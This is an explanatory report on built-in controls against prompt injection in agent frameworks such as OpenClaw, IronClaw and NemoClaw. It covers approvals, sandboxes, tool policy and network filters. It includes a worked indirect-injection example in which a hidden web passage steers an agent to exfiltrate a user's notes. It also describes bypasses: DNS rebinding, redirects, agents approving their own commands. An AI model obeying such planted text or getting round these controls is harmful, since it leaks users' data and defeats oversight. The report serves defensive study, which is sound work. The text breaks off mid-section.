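# Built-in security controls in open-source LLM agent frameworks and their effect on prompt-injection risk

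## How an agent framework works and where injected instructions enter

An agent framework is software that runs a large language model in a loop, passing it content and carrying out the tool calls it generates. A tool is a function the model can call, such as fetching a web page, writing a file or running a shell command. OpenClaw, the best-known open-source framework, appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can work with the user's files, email, calendar and command line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had about 366,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026, along with more than 100 published vulnerabilities. Related projects include Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; IronClaw, a security-focused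 reimplementation of OpenClaw; and LangChain, a library for building agents.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker sends the text to the agent, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or file. An agent framework turns the model's output into actions, so a successful injection can delete a file or leak a password, whereas in a plain chatbot it produces a bad answer.

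The frameworks' built-in controls against prompt injection do three different jobs. Some make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, some limit what the model can do if it follows them, and some keep out malicious extensions. A control can do one of these jobs well without helping with the other two.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user sends her agent a link over Telegram and asks for a summary of the page. The page contains an ordinary article and a passage, hidden from human readers, that tells any AI agent reading it to send out its user's private notes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example to explain indirect injection.

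The user's message first reaches the gateway, the always-running process that receives messages, builds the model's input and dispatches tool calls. The gateway checks who sent the message, for instance against a list of approved accounts. The user is on the list, so the message passes. The attacker has sent the gateway nothing at all, which leaves a check on senders with nothing to catch. (Scheduled jobs and automatic notifications from other services can start the same loop with no user present.)

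Next the framework assembles the context, which OpenClaw's *Context* defines as everything the framework sends to the model for a run. Pirch and colleagues describe the system prompt as a function of five inputs: the agent's identity, relevant memories, the available tools, descriptions of the installed skills, and the session state. The user's message follows the system prompt and is a small part of the context. In an example from OpenClaw's documentation, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the machine-readable tool definitions add about 8,000 more.

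Call the system prompt *s* and the user's message *u*. The model receives the list [*s*, *u*] and returns an output *x₁*, in this case a call to the web-fetching tool with the link as its argument. The framework parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result *r₁*, the text of the page, to the list. Then it runs the model again on the longer list:

*x₂* = LLM([*s*, *u*, *x₁*, *r₁*])

The attacker wrote part of *r₁*, which is now in the same input as the user's request. If the model treats the page as content to summarize, *x₂* is a summary. If it follows the attacker's planted instructions instead, *x₂* is a call to open the notes, and *x₃* may be a call to send them to an outside address. Without a control to stop them, the framework executes these calls the same way it executed the first one.

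The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit, and the gateway then delivers a reply. How much of the intermediate work the user sees depends on the channel and its settings. She may well get a correct summary and no sign that anything else happened. The framework also stores a record of the session. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists persistence as the last stage of a run, after intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution and streaming.

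### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program, for example, sends the query and the user's input separately, so nothing typed into a form can become part of the query. A language model has a single input. The framework can label one piece as the system prompt and another as tool output, but the labels are part of that input too, and they work only to the extent that training has taught the model to treat the labeled pieces differently. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces the weakness to combining trusted instructions and untrusted data in one context window.

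Frameworks usually include security guidance in the files that make up the system prompt, with instructions to distrust outside content. Pirch and colleagues point out that nothing outside the model enforces this guidance, so text that comes later in the context can override it.

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on instructions it reads, such as setup steps in a file or a request in a colleague's email. A model that ignored every instruction in outside content would fail at these tasks. It has to infer which instructions the user would endorse, and an attacker can write text that causes it to infer wrongly.

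Newer models resist better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a crowdsourced 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. These figures are second-hand, and the contest counted a success only when the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the models may have obeyed a larger share of attacks. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The OpenClaw page also mentions published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

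Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted. They consider injection-proof models infeasible for the foreseeable future, and they want the framework's protections to hold even when an attacker controls the model's output. OpenClaw's own advice is similar. It recommends choosing a strong model as the first and easiest layer of defense, and relying on hard enforcement to prevent any damage the user could not accept.

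### The routes by which planted text arrives

Messages are the direct route for injected instructions. Anyone whose messages the gateway accepts can address the model, and in a group chat that may include strangers. Restricting who can message the agent narrows this route but leaves the indirect ones open. The OpenClaw project states that injection doesn't require public messaging, since any untrusted content the agent reads can carry instructions.

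Indirect injection can enter through web pages, search results and files, including attachments, emails, shared documents, pasted logs and source code. Xu and Chen list manipulated tool output as a separate class of attack, but it counts as indirect injection under the definition used here. It can enter through any tool whose results an outsider can influence, such as a calendar lookup that returns an invitation a stranger wrote.

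A skill is a folder that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. It contains written instructions in a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. Training a model to ignore commands in outside data, such as the text of a web page, gives little protection against a malicious skill, because the model is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

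An injection that enters an agent's memory can persist long after its original source has disappeared, as Wang and colleagues warn. The frameworks that Pirch and colleagues studied keep long-term notes in text files and load them into later sessions. They also summarise long conversations when the context fills up, and planted text can survive in the summaries. In the example, the hidden passage might be written to make the agent record a false preference, such as that the user wants copies of all summaries sent to a certain address. That instruction would return with the next session's memories even if the user closed the conversation and never opened the page again.

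### Tools, skills and plugins

Tools are one of three kinds of component that extend an agent framework. OpenClaw's *Overview* describes a tool as a typed function that the agent can call. The model receives a definition of each available tool, chooses one and fills in the arguments, and ordinary code then executes the call. Injected instructions can therefore influence which tool runs and with what arguments, but cannot by themselves change the tool's code.

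A skill's written instructions take effect only through the model. OpenClaw puts the skill's name and description in the context, and the model reads the full text when a task calls for it. The model then chooses which tool calls to make. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. This makes it hard to know from a skill's text what it will do. A script bundled with a skill, however, is ordinary code that runs without further involvement from the model once a tool call starts it.

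A plugin is native code that the framework loads into its own process, where it can add tools, message channels and hooks (functions that run at fixed points in the loop). OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* warns that the rules for managing native plugins do not provide a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network that code can reach. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory dated 3 March, also describes OpenClaw plugins as trusted code running in-process. The agent calls a plugin's tools through the model, but the plugin's own code runs without going through it. A malicious plugin therefore doesn't need prompt injection, and even a model that resisted every injection would not stop it.

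### Where a control can act

A control can act before text reaches the model. In the example, the framework could mark the fetched page as untrusted, or run a detector over it and remove the hidden passage. Controls on text mostly keep the model from obeying injected instructions. The framework also decides at this stage which tools to offer. When OpenClaw's tool policy removes a tool, the model does not receive its definition for that turn. An agent with no tool for reading files or sending messages may still try to follow the hidden passage, but it cannot deliver the notes.

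The framework can next intervene after the model produces a tool call, such as one to send a file, and before the call runs. OpenClaw provides a hook at this point that lets a plugin inspect the call and block it. The framework can also ask the user for approval. A check here looks at a specific action with specific arguments, which is easier to judge by rule than a page of prose. Harmful actions that resemble legitimate ones are harder to catch, because agents often send files to people and the call itself does not show whether the user or an injected instruction prompted it.

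The last place is the boundary of the machine or network. A sandbox can hide the notes from the agent's tools, and an outbound allowlist, which permits connections only to named destinations, can stop the notes from leaving. These limits apply even when the model follows injected instructions, but they are coarse. Pirch and colleagues observe that agents use the same messaging servers to reach friendly and hostile contacts, so a rule that permits connections to Telegram also permits messages to the attacker's account.

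The separation between these places also matters. Pirch and colleagues, who compare agents with operating systems, found that in many OpenClaw-style frameworks the model interface, tool execution, memory and file access share a single zone of trust. A tool that can write to the framework's own files may then be able to change the settings of the check meant to restrain it.

Extensions need an even earlier check, at installation. Checking a skill means inspecting its text before the model reads it. Once a plugin is installed, its code runs inside the gateway and only a sandbox around the entire gateway would contain it, so installation is almost the only opportunity to check it.

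### Measuring attack success and utility

Researchers usually judge these controls by attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Testers can measure utility with or without an attack present. Three hypothetical agents, each given 100 attacks and, separately, 100 harmless tasks, show why neither measure is enough alone.

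| Imaginary agent | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Has no controls | 60% | 90% |
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% |
| Has some controls | 15% | 80% |

The agent that refuses everything has the best attack success score but is useless, while utility is highest for the agent that lets 60 attacks through. The third agent completes ten fewer tasks than the second but lets 45 fewer attacks through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the attacks would have done, which neither metric measures.

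Measuring utility during an attack reveals a loss that does not show up on harmless tasks. Suppose a detector finds the hidden passage in the example and discards the whole page. The notes stay private, but the user gets no summary.

Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Pirch and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack was possible at all, so they counted it as successful if any of three trials reached its goal. Under that rule, an attack that works 30% of the time would count as successful about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), assuming independent trials. The contest that OpenClaw cites also required concealment, which lowers the rate. Percentages from tests with different rules are therefore not directly comparable. A low attack success rate sometimes means only that the model was too weak to carry out the attacker's steps, in which case it will usually also do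 poorly on legitimate tasks of similar difficulty.

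## The controls OpenClaw ships, and which are on by default

By default, OpenClaw restricts who can message the agent but places few limits on what the agent can do. A stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of a reply from the model. When the model runs shell commands, they execute on the user's own computer without an approval prompt or a sandbox.

Documentation from spring 2026 already described both of these permissive defaults, and later documentation shows no change to either. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still gave the no-prompt setting on 25 November 2026, and in September the project's security pages still called sandboxing opt-in. OpenClaw often releases new versions, with the year and month in their numbers. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection of the project's announcements, lists three for 10 November: 2026.11.3, 2026.9.37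 and a beta of 2026.11.5. Version 2026.9.37 is a maintenance release that adds fixes to the late-September software, so two users who both update promptly may have different defaults.

### Who can start a run

The gateway first decides whether to accept a connection or message. On an ordinary installation, it binds to loopback, so only programs on the same computer can connect to it directly. Chat apps need a separate check because anyone who knows the agent's account can write to it. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. The owner must approve the pairing before that person's messages reach the model. An allowlist controls group access, and in most groups the agent responds only to messages that mention it.

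Documented exceptions include OpenClaw's container images, which listen on an exposed network address by default, so whoever runs one has to add authentication. A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, also accept every member of the workspace. As the OpenClaw maintainers warned in May 2026, everyone permitted to message a shared agent can steer the same set of tools, even when each person has a private session.

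Pairing and allowlists don't protect against indirect injection. They control who can trigger the agent, while a separate setting, `contextVisibility`, controls whose words the model sees as background, such as quoted replies and earlier messages in a thread. Its default in the May documentation was "all", so in a group, text from an unapproved sender could still reach the model if an approved member replied to it and mentioned the agent. The "allowlist" value drops background text from unapproved senders.

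### Which tools the model receives

Tool policy determines which tools are available in a run. Users can choose a profile (a preset such as "messaging" or "minimal") and add their own allow and deny lists. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, a denial always takes precedence, so neither the sandbox setting nor elevated mode, which runs commands outside the sandbox, can restore a denied tool.

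The policy matches tools by name, regardless of what they can do. If a user denies `write`, the file-writing tool, but allows `exec`, the shell tool, the agent can still change files through shell commands. Only a sandbox or a restriction on commands would prevent that.

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying four tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. The `gateway` tool reads the configuration, which can expose secrets, and starts software updates. `cron` creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` let one agent delegate work to another or send it messages. The user has to add this deny list to the configuration. OpenClaw reserves `gateway` for the agent's owner, but that may not help when the owner asks the agent to summarize a malicious page.

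Some messaging defaults are also broad. An agent with the message tool can send messages to conversations and chat apps other than the one the request came from. Agents on the same gateway can message each other. Version 2026.9.2 loosened the defaults further, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*. If the user leaves out the relevant settings, agents with session tools can read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. An injection that takes over one agent could then reach material from outside that agent's own conversation.

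Version 2026.8.1 moved in the other direction by giving users a way to restrict a single session. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four choices:

- **Read only** removes the tools that change files and blocks shell commands.
- **Ask me** limits file tools to the session's folder and asks the user about commands that are not on the allowlist.
- **Auto-review** has the same file limit and gives a language model the first decision on those commands.
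- **Full access** lifts the file limit and the command review, and only an administrator can select it.

These modes are optional. A new session with no mode inherits the general configuration, and OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes that existing sessions keep their earlier permissions. Upgrading therefore adds no restrictions until someone picks a mode.

OpenClaw's documentation gives conflicting defaults for `apply_patch`, a tool that edits files. In September, the permissions page described the tool as confined to the agent's working folder unless the user lifted the limit. By 16 November, the page on session modes described it as able to write elsewhere on the computer by default. The May documentation had listed that looser setting among the "insecure or dangerous" ones that the audit command flags. Users who want the limit are safer setting it explicitly.

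### Approval before a command runs

When the model calls the shell tool, OpenClaw applies its policy for host commands. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five modes, which differ mainly in how they handle a command that is not on the user's allowlist.

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Blocked without a prompt |
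| `ask` | Runs | The user decides |
| `auto` | Runs | A reviewing model allows it, refuses it or asks the user |
| `full` (default) | Runs | Runs |

The default applies to commands on the gateway's computer and on paired devices, but for a sandbox host the default is `deny`. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* for version 2026.5.7 describes the same behavior as "YOLO mode", so the default has lasted through at least half a year of releases.

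OpenClaw has tightened its default for approval prompts that go unanswered because the user is away or no approval screen is available. In early May, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed the default fallback as `full`, which adds no restriction of its own. By November, OpenClaw refused the command unless the user had chosen another fallback. The change affects only users who have turned prompts on.

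#### How an approval works

An allowlist entry can name a program, a program in a particular location, or a program with particular arguments. If the model chains several commands, each one has to match an entry. Entries for programs that run other code are risky. For example, allowlisting Python without restricting its arguments allows any Python code that the model writes into the command. The `strictInlineEval` setting sends such commands for review instead, but it is off by default.

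After the user approves a command, OpenClaw records its exact text, the working folder and the program that will run. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record the script's contents. It checks these again just before launch and refuses to run the command if they have changed. This prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless script and then rewriting it before it runs. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one script file to check, it refuses to run the command under an approval.

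The maintainers acknowledge that the check covers only the script the user reviewed, not other files the script loads, which may change. Since version 2026.8.1, choosing "always allow" has permitted only the same command, with the same arguments, in the same folder. The permission was broader before then. Older saved permissions without a folder restriction stop working after the upgrade.

In `auto` mode, the reviewing model can approve a single run of a low- or medium-risk command. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer alternative or ask the user. OpenClaw brings in a human after three refusals in a row or if the reviewer fails. This mode reduces the number of approval prompts, but it lets a second language model, which can also make mistakes, decide what a fixed rule or a person otherwise would.

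An agent that can control the screen might click the approval button itself. On macOS, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while an approval is pending. This protection does not cover browser automation or third-party control programs. The OpenClaw maintainers advise against combining command-approval prompts with unrestricted computer control for a model the user does not trust.

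#### What approvals leave uncovered

The command policy governs only shell commands, and an injection may not need one. In the example of the web page with a hidden passage, the agent has to read the user's notes and send them to an attacker, and OpenClaw has built-in tools for both steps that don't use shell commands. Even in `ask` mode, the agent could therefore send the notes without prompting the user if the file tool could reach them and the message tool could reach the attacker. Preventing this requires tool policy, limits on file access or restrictions on messaging.

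An agent can also ask OpenClaw to change its own configuration. In a session with full access, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without a prompt. It does the same in an installation whose effective settings leave commands unrestricted. An explicit grant of full access can also cover installing plugins, whose code runs inside the gateway. The model cannot approve an increase in its own authority to make such changes, which blocks the most direct form of abuse. Users who want to review every change can set `autoApproveChanges` to false.

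### The optional sandbox

A sandbox is the control most likely to contain an agent that has already followed an injected instruction. OpenClaw's sandbox runs the command and file tools in an isolated environment, usually a Docker container on the same computer, though users can also run them on another machine.

The container's settings are strict once a user turns it on. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as of July 2026, describes a container with no network access, a read-only system disk and no special Linux privileges. By default the container also has no access to the agent's ordinary working folder, so in the web-page example the file tool would look inside the container and not find the notes. Users can connect extra folders, but OpenClaw blocks system directories and the usual locations of passwords and keys.

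All of this depends on the sandbox mode, which is `off` by default. That default appears in the documentation for version 2026.6.9 and in the July and September documentation. A second mode, `non-main`, isolates group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the agent's main session on the host. It suits a user who is mainly worried about other people in group chats. Containing an injection from a page that the agent reads in its main session would require the third mode, `all`.

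When the sandbox is off, a command that leaves the location to OpenClaw runs on the gateway's computer. A command that explicitly requires a sandbox fails, according to the OpenClaw page on prompt injection. OpenClaw also stops with an error if the default container image is missing, rather than substituting another.

Even when every session runs in a sandbox, the gateway and its loaded plugins run outside it. The gateway keeps its connections to WhatsApp, Telegram and other services, so the agent can still send chat messages when the container's network is blocked. Elevated mode can also run commands outside the sandbox for permitted users. A separate option is to run the whole gateway, including its plugins, in a container.

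The maintainers describe the sandbox as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage from a model's mistakes. It also interferes with some legitimate work. The agent cannot install software packages without network access, and the default image lacks Node, a program some skills need. A user with these problems has to build a different image or loosen the isolation.

### The security audit command

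The last control, `openclaw security audit`, is a command that users run to inspect an installation's settings, separately from request handling. It looks for settings that let strangers trigger the agent, powerful tools in open chats, weak authentication, exposed browser controls, unsafe file permissions and plugins that load without an explicit allowlist. It also warns about older models, which tend to be less resistant to injection. With `--deep`, it also probes the running gateway.

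Some of the most useful checks find settings that give a false impression of safety. For example, a user may have configured a container but left sandbox mode off, or written a rule meant to block dangerous text inside shell commands when OpenClaw compares the rule only with the names of device commands.

The audit reports these problems but does not stop the agent from running. Its `--fix` option makes a small set of repairs. According to the May documentation, it changed common open-group settings to allowlists, turned the redaction of sensitive data in logs back on, and tightened file permissions. It did not turn on command approvals or the sandbox. The audit also flags the unrestricted command setting, but the maintainers describe that finding as a warning about the general setup, and the setting as the chosen default for a trusted personal assistant.

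The same documentation includes a "hardened baseline" for users who want tighter limits. It requires a token to connect to the gateway, separates the sessions of different senders, blocks shell commands, and removes the file and automation tools. Under these settings, an agent that obeyed an injected instruction would have no file tool to open the user's notes. It also could not organize the user's files or run their scripts. The maintainers suggest re-enabling tools one at a time for trusted agents.

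### What the project counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a security report without action if it shows only that injected text changed the model's behavior. They require the report to show that the attack crossed a boundary, such as authentication, tool policy, an approval or the sandbox.

Whether a report of the web-page attack is in scope depends on whether a control failed. The report is out of scope if the hidden passage gets the agent to send the notes with tools that the user has left available, because every control worked as configured. It is in scope if the passage gets the agent to run a command that the user's allowlist should have blocked. The harm to the user could be the same in both cases.

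The maintainers also exclude claims that assume hostile users sharing one gateway. Reports that the model can see quoted text from an unapproved sender count as hardening suggestions unless they also demonstrate a bypass.

A practical argument for this policy is that a developer can fix a faulty allowlist, but no patch to OpenClaw will make a language model reliably ignore malicious instructions. However, the policy also means that the project's published advisories mainly cover failures of OpenClaw's boundaries, so they are poor evidence of how often an injection succeeds without breaking one.

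The maintainers appear to take injection seriously even though these reports are excluded. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*, the project's security policy advises operators to assume that injection can manipulate the agent and does not treat the model as a trusted party. The OpenClaw threat model, a public catalog of possible attacks, covers both direct and indirect injection. According to *OpenClaw security*, a third-party guide, the catalog contains 37 threats and ranks six as critical, including direct prompt injection. This ranking is second-hand and may not reflect the risk that remains after controls are applied.

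### One trusted operator and the problem of defaults

The maintainers justify the permissive defaults by assuming that each gateway belongs to one trusted operator, who owns the computer and directs the agent. They therefore treat the agent's commands as the operator's own, and approvals as a way to catch accidents. The May documentation describes running commands without an approval prompt as "intentional UX" and recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other, preferably on separate computers or user accounts.

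This reasoning works for threats from other users. A single owner gains little from separation between accounts, and may find it tiresome to confirm commands that follow directly from her own request. The reasoning works less well for indirect injection, because a trustworthy operator can still ask the agent to read a malicious web page that someone else wrote.

OpenClaw's maintainers can argue that they provide the necessary restrictions (tool policy, approvals and a sandbox) and explain how to enable them. A developer who wants an agent to manage a disposable test machine may reasonably leave all three off.

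The objection is that most users keep the defaults. This claim is based more on general experience with software settings than on a count of OpenClaw installations, but the project's wording makes it more plausible. *Security* opens by calling the defaults conservative, and tells readers who keep them that they are "in good shape". This is a fair description of the access controls, but a user could easily think it covers the whole system, including an agent that reads her email and can run any command on her computer.

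The optional restrictions don't protect such a user. If an injected instruction causes her agent to run a shell command, the command runs without an approval prompt or a sandbox. She depends on the model to resist the injection and on OpenClaw's marking of outside content as untrusted, which also works only if the model acts on it. A compromise would be to require approval for commands only in sessions that have read outside content. Users would then see no prompts during simple conversations, but many useful tasks involve reading outside content and could still trigger them.

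### Controls across five frameworks

The table lists OpenClaw's controls alongside those of four other projects: Hermes Agent, a self-hosted assistant from Nous Research; Nanobot; OpenHands, a platform for coding agents; and LangChain. The OpenClaw entries are based on its documentation from May to November 2026. "Optional" means that the user has to configure, select or run the control. "Unverified" means that the framework may or may not have the control.

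| Control | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Nanobot | OpenHands | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing or allowlists for senders | On by default, with exceptions for some channels | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Filtering of quoted text by sender | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Marking of outside content as untrusted | On by default | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
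| User-defined tool deny list | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Approval before host commands | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Review of code written inside a command | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Sandbox for tools | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Container around the whole gateway | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
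| Built-in local blocking of dangerous plugin code at installation | Absent | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Security audit command | Optional | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

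## Filters on network addresses and domains

OpenClaw leaves its sandbox and command approvals off by default, but its web-fetching tool refuses to connect to the user's own computer or to private networks. This check, called an address filter, guards against server-side request forgery (SSRF) attacks. IronClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container, restrict some or all traffic more strictly with an outbound allowlist.

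Both kinds of filter limit what an agent can do after it has followed an injected instruction, but they do not make the model less likely to follow one.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets someone else's computer to send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach. Many services trust requests from the same machine or local network. A database may accept local connections without a password, and a home router may show its settings page only to devices on the home network. A program running inside the network can contact these services even when an outsider can't.

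On rented cloud servers, the most valuable target is often the metadata service. Software on the server can send a web request to 169.254.169.254 and receive information about the machine, sometimes including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. The documentation of Crawlee, a web-crawling library, warns that if strangers can submit URLs to a crawler over the web and read the responses, they can use it to get the machine's credentials from the metadata service.

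An agent that fetches URLs has much the same problem, because the model picks the URL and any text it has read can influence the choice. The attacker needs one more step than with a crawler, which returns the page directly to the stranger who asked for it. An agent's fetching tool returns the page to the model, so the injected instructions must also get the agent to pass the content on, for instance in a message or a second web request.

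How much an attacker can gain depends on where the agent runs. A laptop has no metadata service, but it may share a network with a router, a file server or office systems. Cloud providers can require a special header or token on metadata requests, which a plain page fetch does not include. An agent that can write its own requests in a shell could add the header or token.

### How an address filter works

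A complete filter for URLs that the model passes to the fetching tool has six steps, and an attacker can bypass it if any step is missing.

The filter first parses the URL to find the host, the part that names the destination. A URL can carry a username before the host, separated by an @ sign. A faulty parser may mistake a trusted name in the username for the host, while the connection goes to the real host after the sign. For this reason, IronClaw's *HTTP endpoint allowlist validation*, in the version 0.24.0 source code, rejects every URL with a username or password. The same address can also be written in several ways. OpenClaw's filter once missed the local address 127.0.0.1 when it was written in a long form of IPv6, the newer address format, according to an advisory listed by GitLab.

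The next step restricts the scheme, the part of a URL before the colon, to `http` and `https`. Without this restriction, a URL that begins with `file:` could make some fetching tools read a local file. OpenClaw's extension for the workplace app Feishu had a related flaw. It accepted a file path in place of a media URL and read the file.

The filter then resolves the host name by looking up its numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Anyone who owns a domain can point it at a private address, so a filter that checked only names would approve `photos.example.com` even if it pointed to the user's router.

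Once the filter has the address, it rejects internal and special-purpose ranges. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Network proxy* recommends blocking the IPv4 ranges below. The number after the slash is how many of the address's 32 bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address whose first number is 10.

| IPv4 range | What uses it |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 | Loopback, the computer itself |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private networks in homes and offices |
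| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local addresses, including the cloud metadata address 169.254.169.254 |
| 0.0.0.0/8 | Unspecified addresses |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Shared addresses inside internet providers' networks |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Network benchmarking |
| 192.0.0.0/24 | Special protocol uses |
| 203.0.113.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 192.0.2.0/24 | Examples in documentation |
| 224.0.0.0/4 | Multicast, which reaches many machines at once |
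| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved |

IPv6 has equivalent ranges, and several of its address formats contain an IPv4 address that needs the same check. Gaps in such a list are easy to overlook. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that OpenClaw's filter omitted several special-use ranges, including the benchmarking range, until version 2026.2.22. The advisory describes the impact as low because an attacker gains something only if a service is reachable at one of those addresses.

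The fifth step is to connect to the address that the filter checked. If the tool looks up the name again when it connects, an attacker who controls the domain can answer the first lookup with a public address and the second with a private one, which is called DNS rebinding. A third-party submission, VulDB's *openclaw &lt;=2026-1-26 SSRF*, describes this gap in OpenClaw's fetching tool up to version 2026.1.26 and links to a fix. The standard remedy is DNS pinning, in which the tool reuses the first answer for the connection.

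Pinning can fail when a program sends web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the program's behalf. OSV's *CVE-2026-22181* (2026) describes this flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.2. OpenClaw checked the address but could then pass the request to the proxy without binding it to that address (OSV, *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375*). Since the fix, OpenClaw has kept pinning for untrusted URLs unless the operator explicitly chooses to rely on a trusted proxy.

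Finally, the filter has to repeat these checks on every redirect, because a web server can answer a request by sending the client to a different URL. If the filter checked only the original URL, it would approve the attacker's public site, and the client would then follow the redirect to the metadata service. According to OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, as of October 2026, the tool checks redirects and follows at most three by default.

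### OpenClaw blocks internal addresses

OpenClaw's fetching tool is on by default, and its filter allows access to the public web. Users can block particular public sites by name. A wildcard rule for `*.ads.example.com` covers its subdomains but not `ads.example.com` itself, which needs its own entry. To let the agent read an internal site, users can make an exception for a single host. A broader setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", allows access to the whole private network.

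The browser tool is harder to filter than the fetching tool, which sends a plain request and runs no scripts. A page in a browser can load other pages, open popups and send requests long after the first check. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* describes a policy that blocks private destinations by default. It also lists traffic that can bypass the policy, including redirects, the first request from a popup, and requests from service workers, which are scripts that run in the background. According to the documentation, preventing bypasses completely requires network isolation or a proxy that enforces the rules.

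These rules cover fetching and browsing. If the model downloads a page with a shell command instead, the command doesn't go through the fetching tool's filter.

Operators can close part of this gap by routing OpenClaw's traffic through their own proxy. The proxy looks up and checks each destination when it connects, which makes DNS rebinding harder, and it can enforce an outbound allowlist. OpenClaw does not supply the proxy, but it includes a command that tests whether the proxy reaches a public page and blocks access to a temporary server on the local machine. According to OpenClaw, shell commands and native add-ons may still connect directly unless they respect the proxy settings.

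### IronClaw lists destinations for sandboxed tools

In IronClaw, by contrast, a tool that runs as WebAssembly (a program format suited to sandboxing) has no network access until its configuration names a destination. Each entry can specify a host, the beginning of a path and the permitted HTTP methods, such as GET, which normally retrieves information, and POST, which normally sends it. A weather tool could therefore be allowed to retrieve forecasts from one service and do nothing else online.

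The check in version 0.24.0 requires an encrypted connection by default and simplifies the path before comparing it, so that a path cannot begin with a permitted folder and then step back out of it. The allowlist code compares domain names without resolving them to IP addresses. DNS rebinding is less of a concern because the attacker does not choose the domain, but a permitted name that later pointed to a private address would pass this check.

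The larger limitation is that some tools run outside IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox. Pirch and colleagues note that this is true of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. A diagram on the third-party site ai-agent-architectures also places the built-in shell and web-request tools outside the sandbox. This probably explains why, when Pirch and colleagues tried to make four agents fetch arbitrary URLs, only NemoClaw prevented it.

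### NemoClaw filters everything that leaves the container

NemoClaw puts the filter outside the agent. It runs OpenClaw in a container, and a separate component called OpenShell intercepts all of the container's outgoing traffic. The same filter applies to traffic from web fetches, shell commands and scripts bundled with skills.

OpenShell blocks any destination that the policy does not list. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* gives a baseline of allowed destinations: NVIDIA's model service, OpenClaw's website and documentation, the skill marketplace ClawHub, and the npm package registry for installing plugins. The baseline has become stricter by dropping GitHub and Telegram, which an NVIDIA page listed among the default destinations in June.

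Users choose a tier of extra permissions during setup. The default, Balanced, adds package registries and a web search service. The Open tier adds messaging, email and other outside services. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the request and prompts the operator to approve or refuse it.

A rule can also name the program allowed to use a destination. With the GitHub preset, for example, only Git can reach github.com. OpenShell identifies the program through the operating system and checks a fingerprint of its file, so a different program with the same name does not gain access.

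OpenShell checks a permitted connection at one of two levels, depending on the rule. At the basic level, it checks the host, port and program, then passes the data along without reading it. At the stricter level, it decrypts the traffic and checks the method and path of each request. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* recommends the stricter level for most web services, but the npm preset uses the basic one because inspection breaks some of npm's connections.

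OpenShell always blocks loopback and link-local addresses, including the metadata address. This also stops legitimate software from getting its cloud credentials from the metadata service. NemoClaw turns that lookup off for OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud, so users have to provide credentials another way.

### Three requests from an injected agent

Suppose the user from the earlier example runs her agent on a cloud server, and the agent obeys the hidden passage in the web page. It has already read her notes. It now tries three requests:

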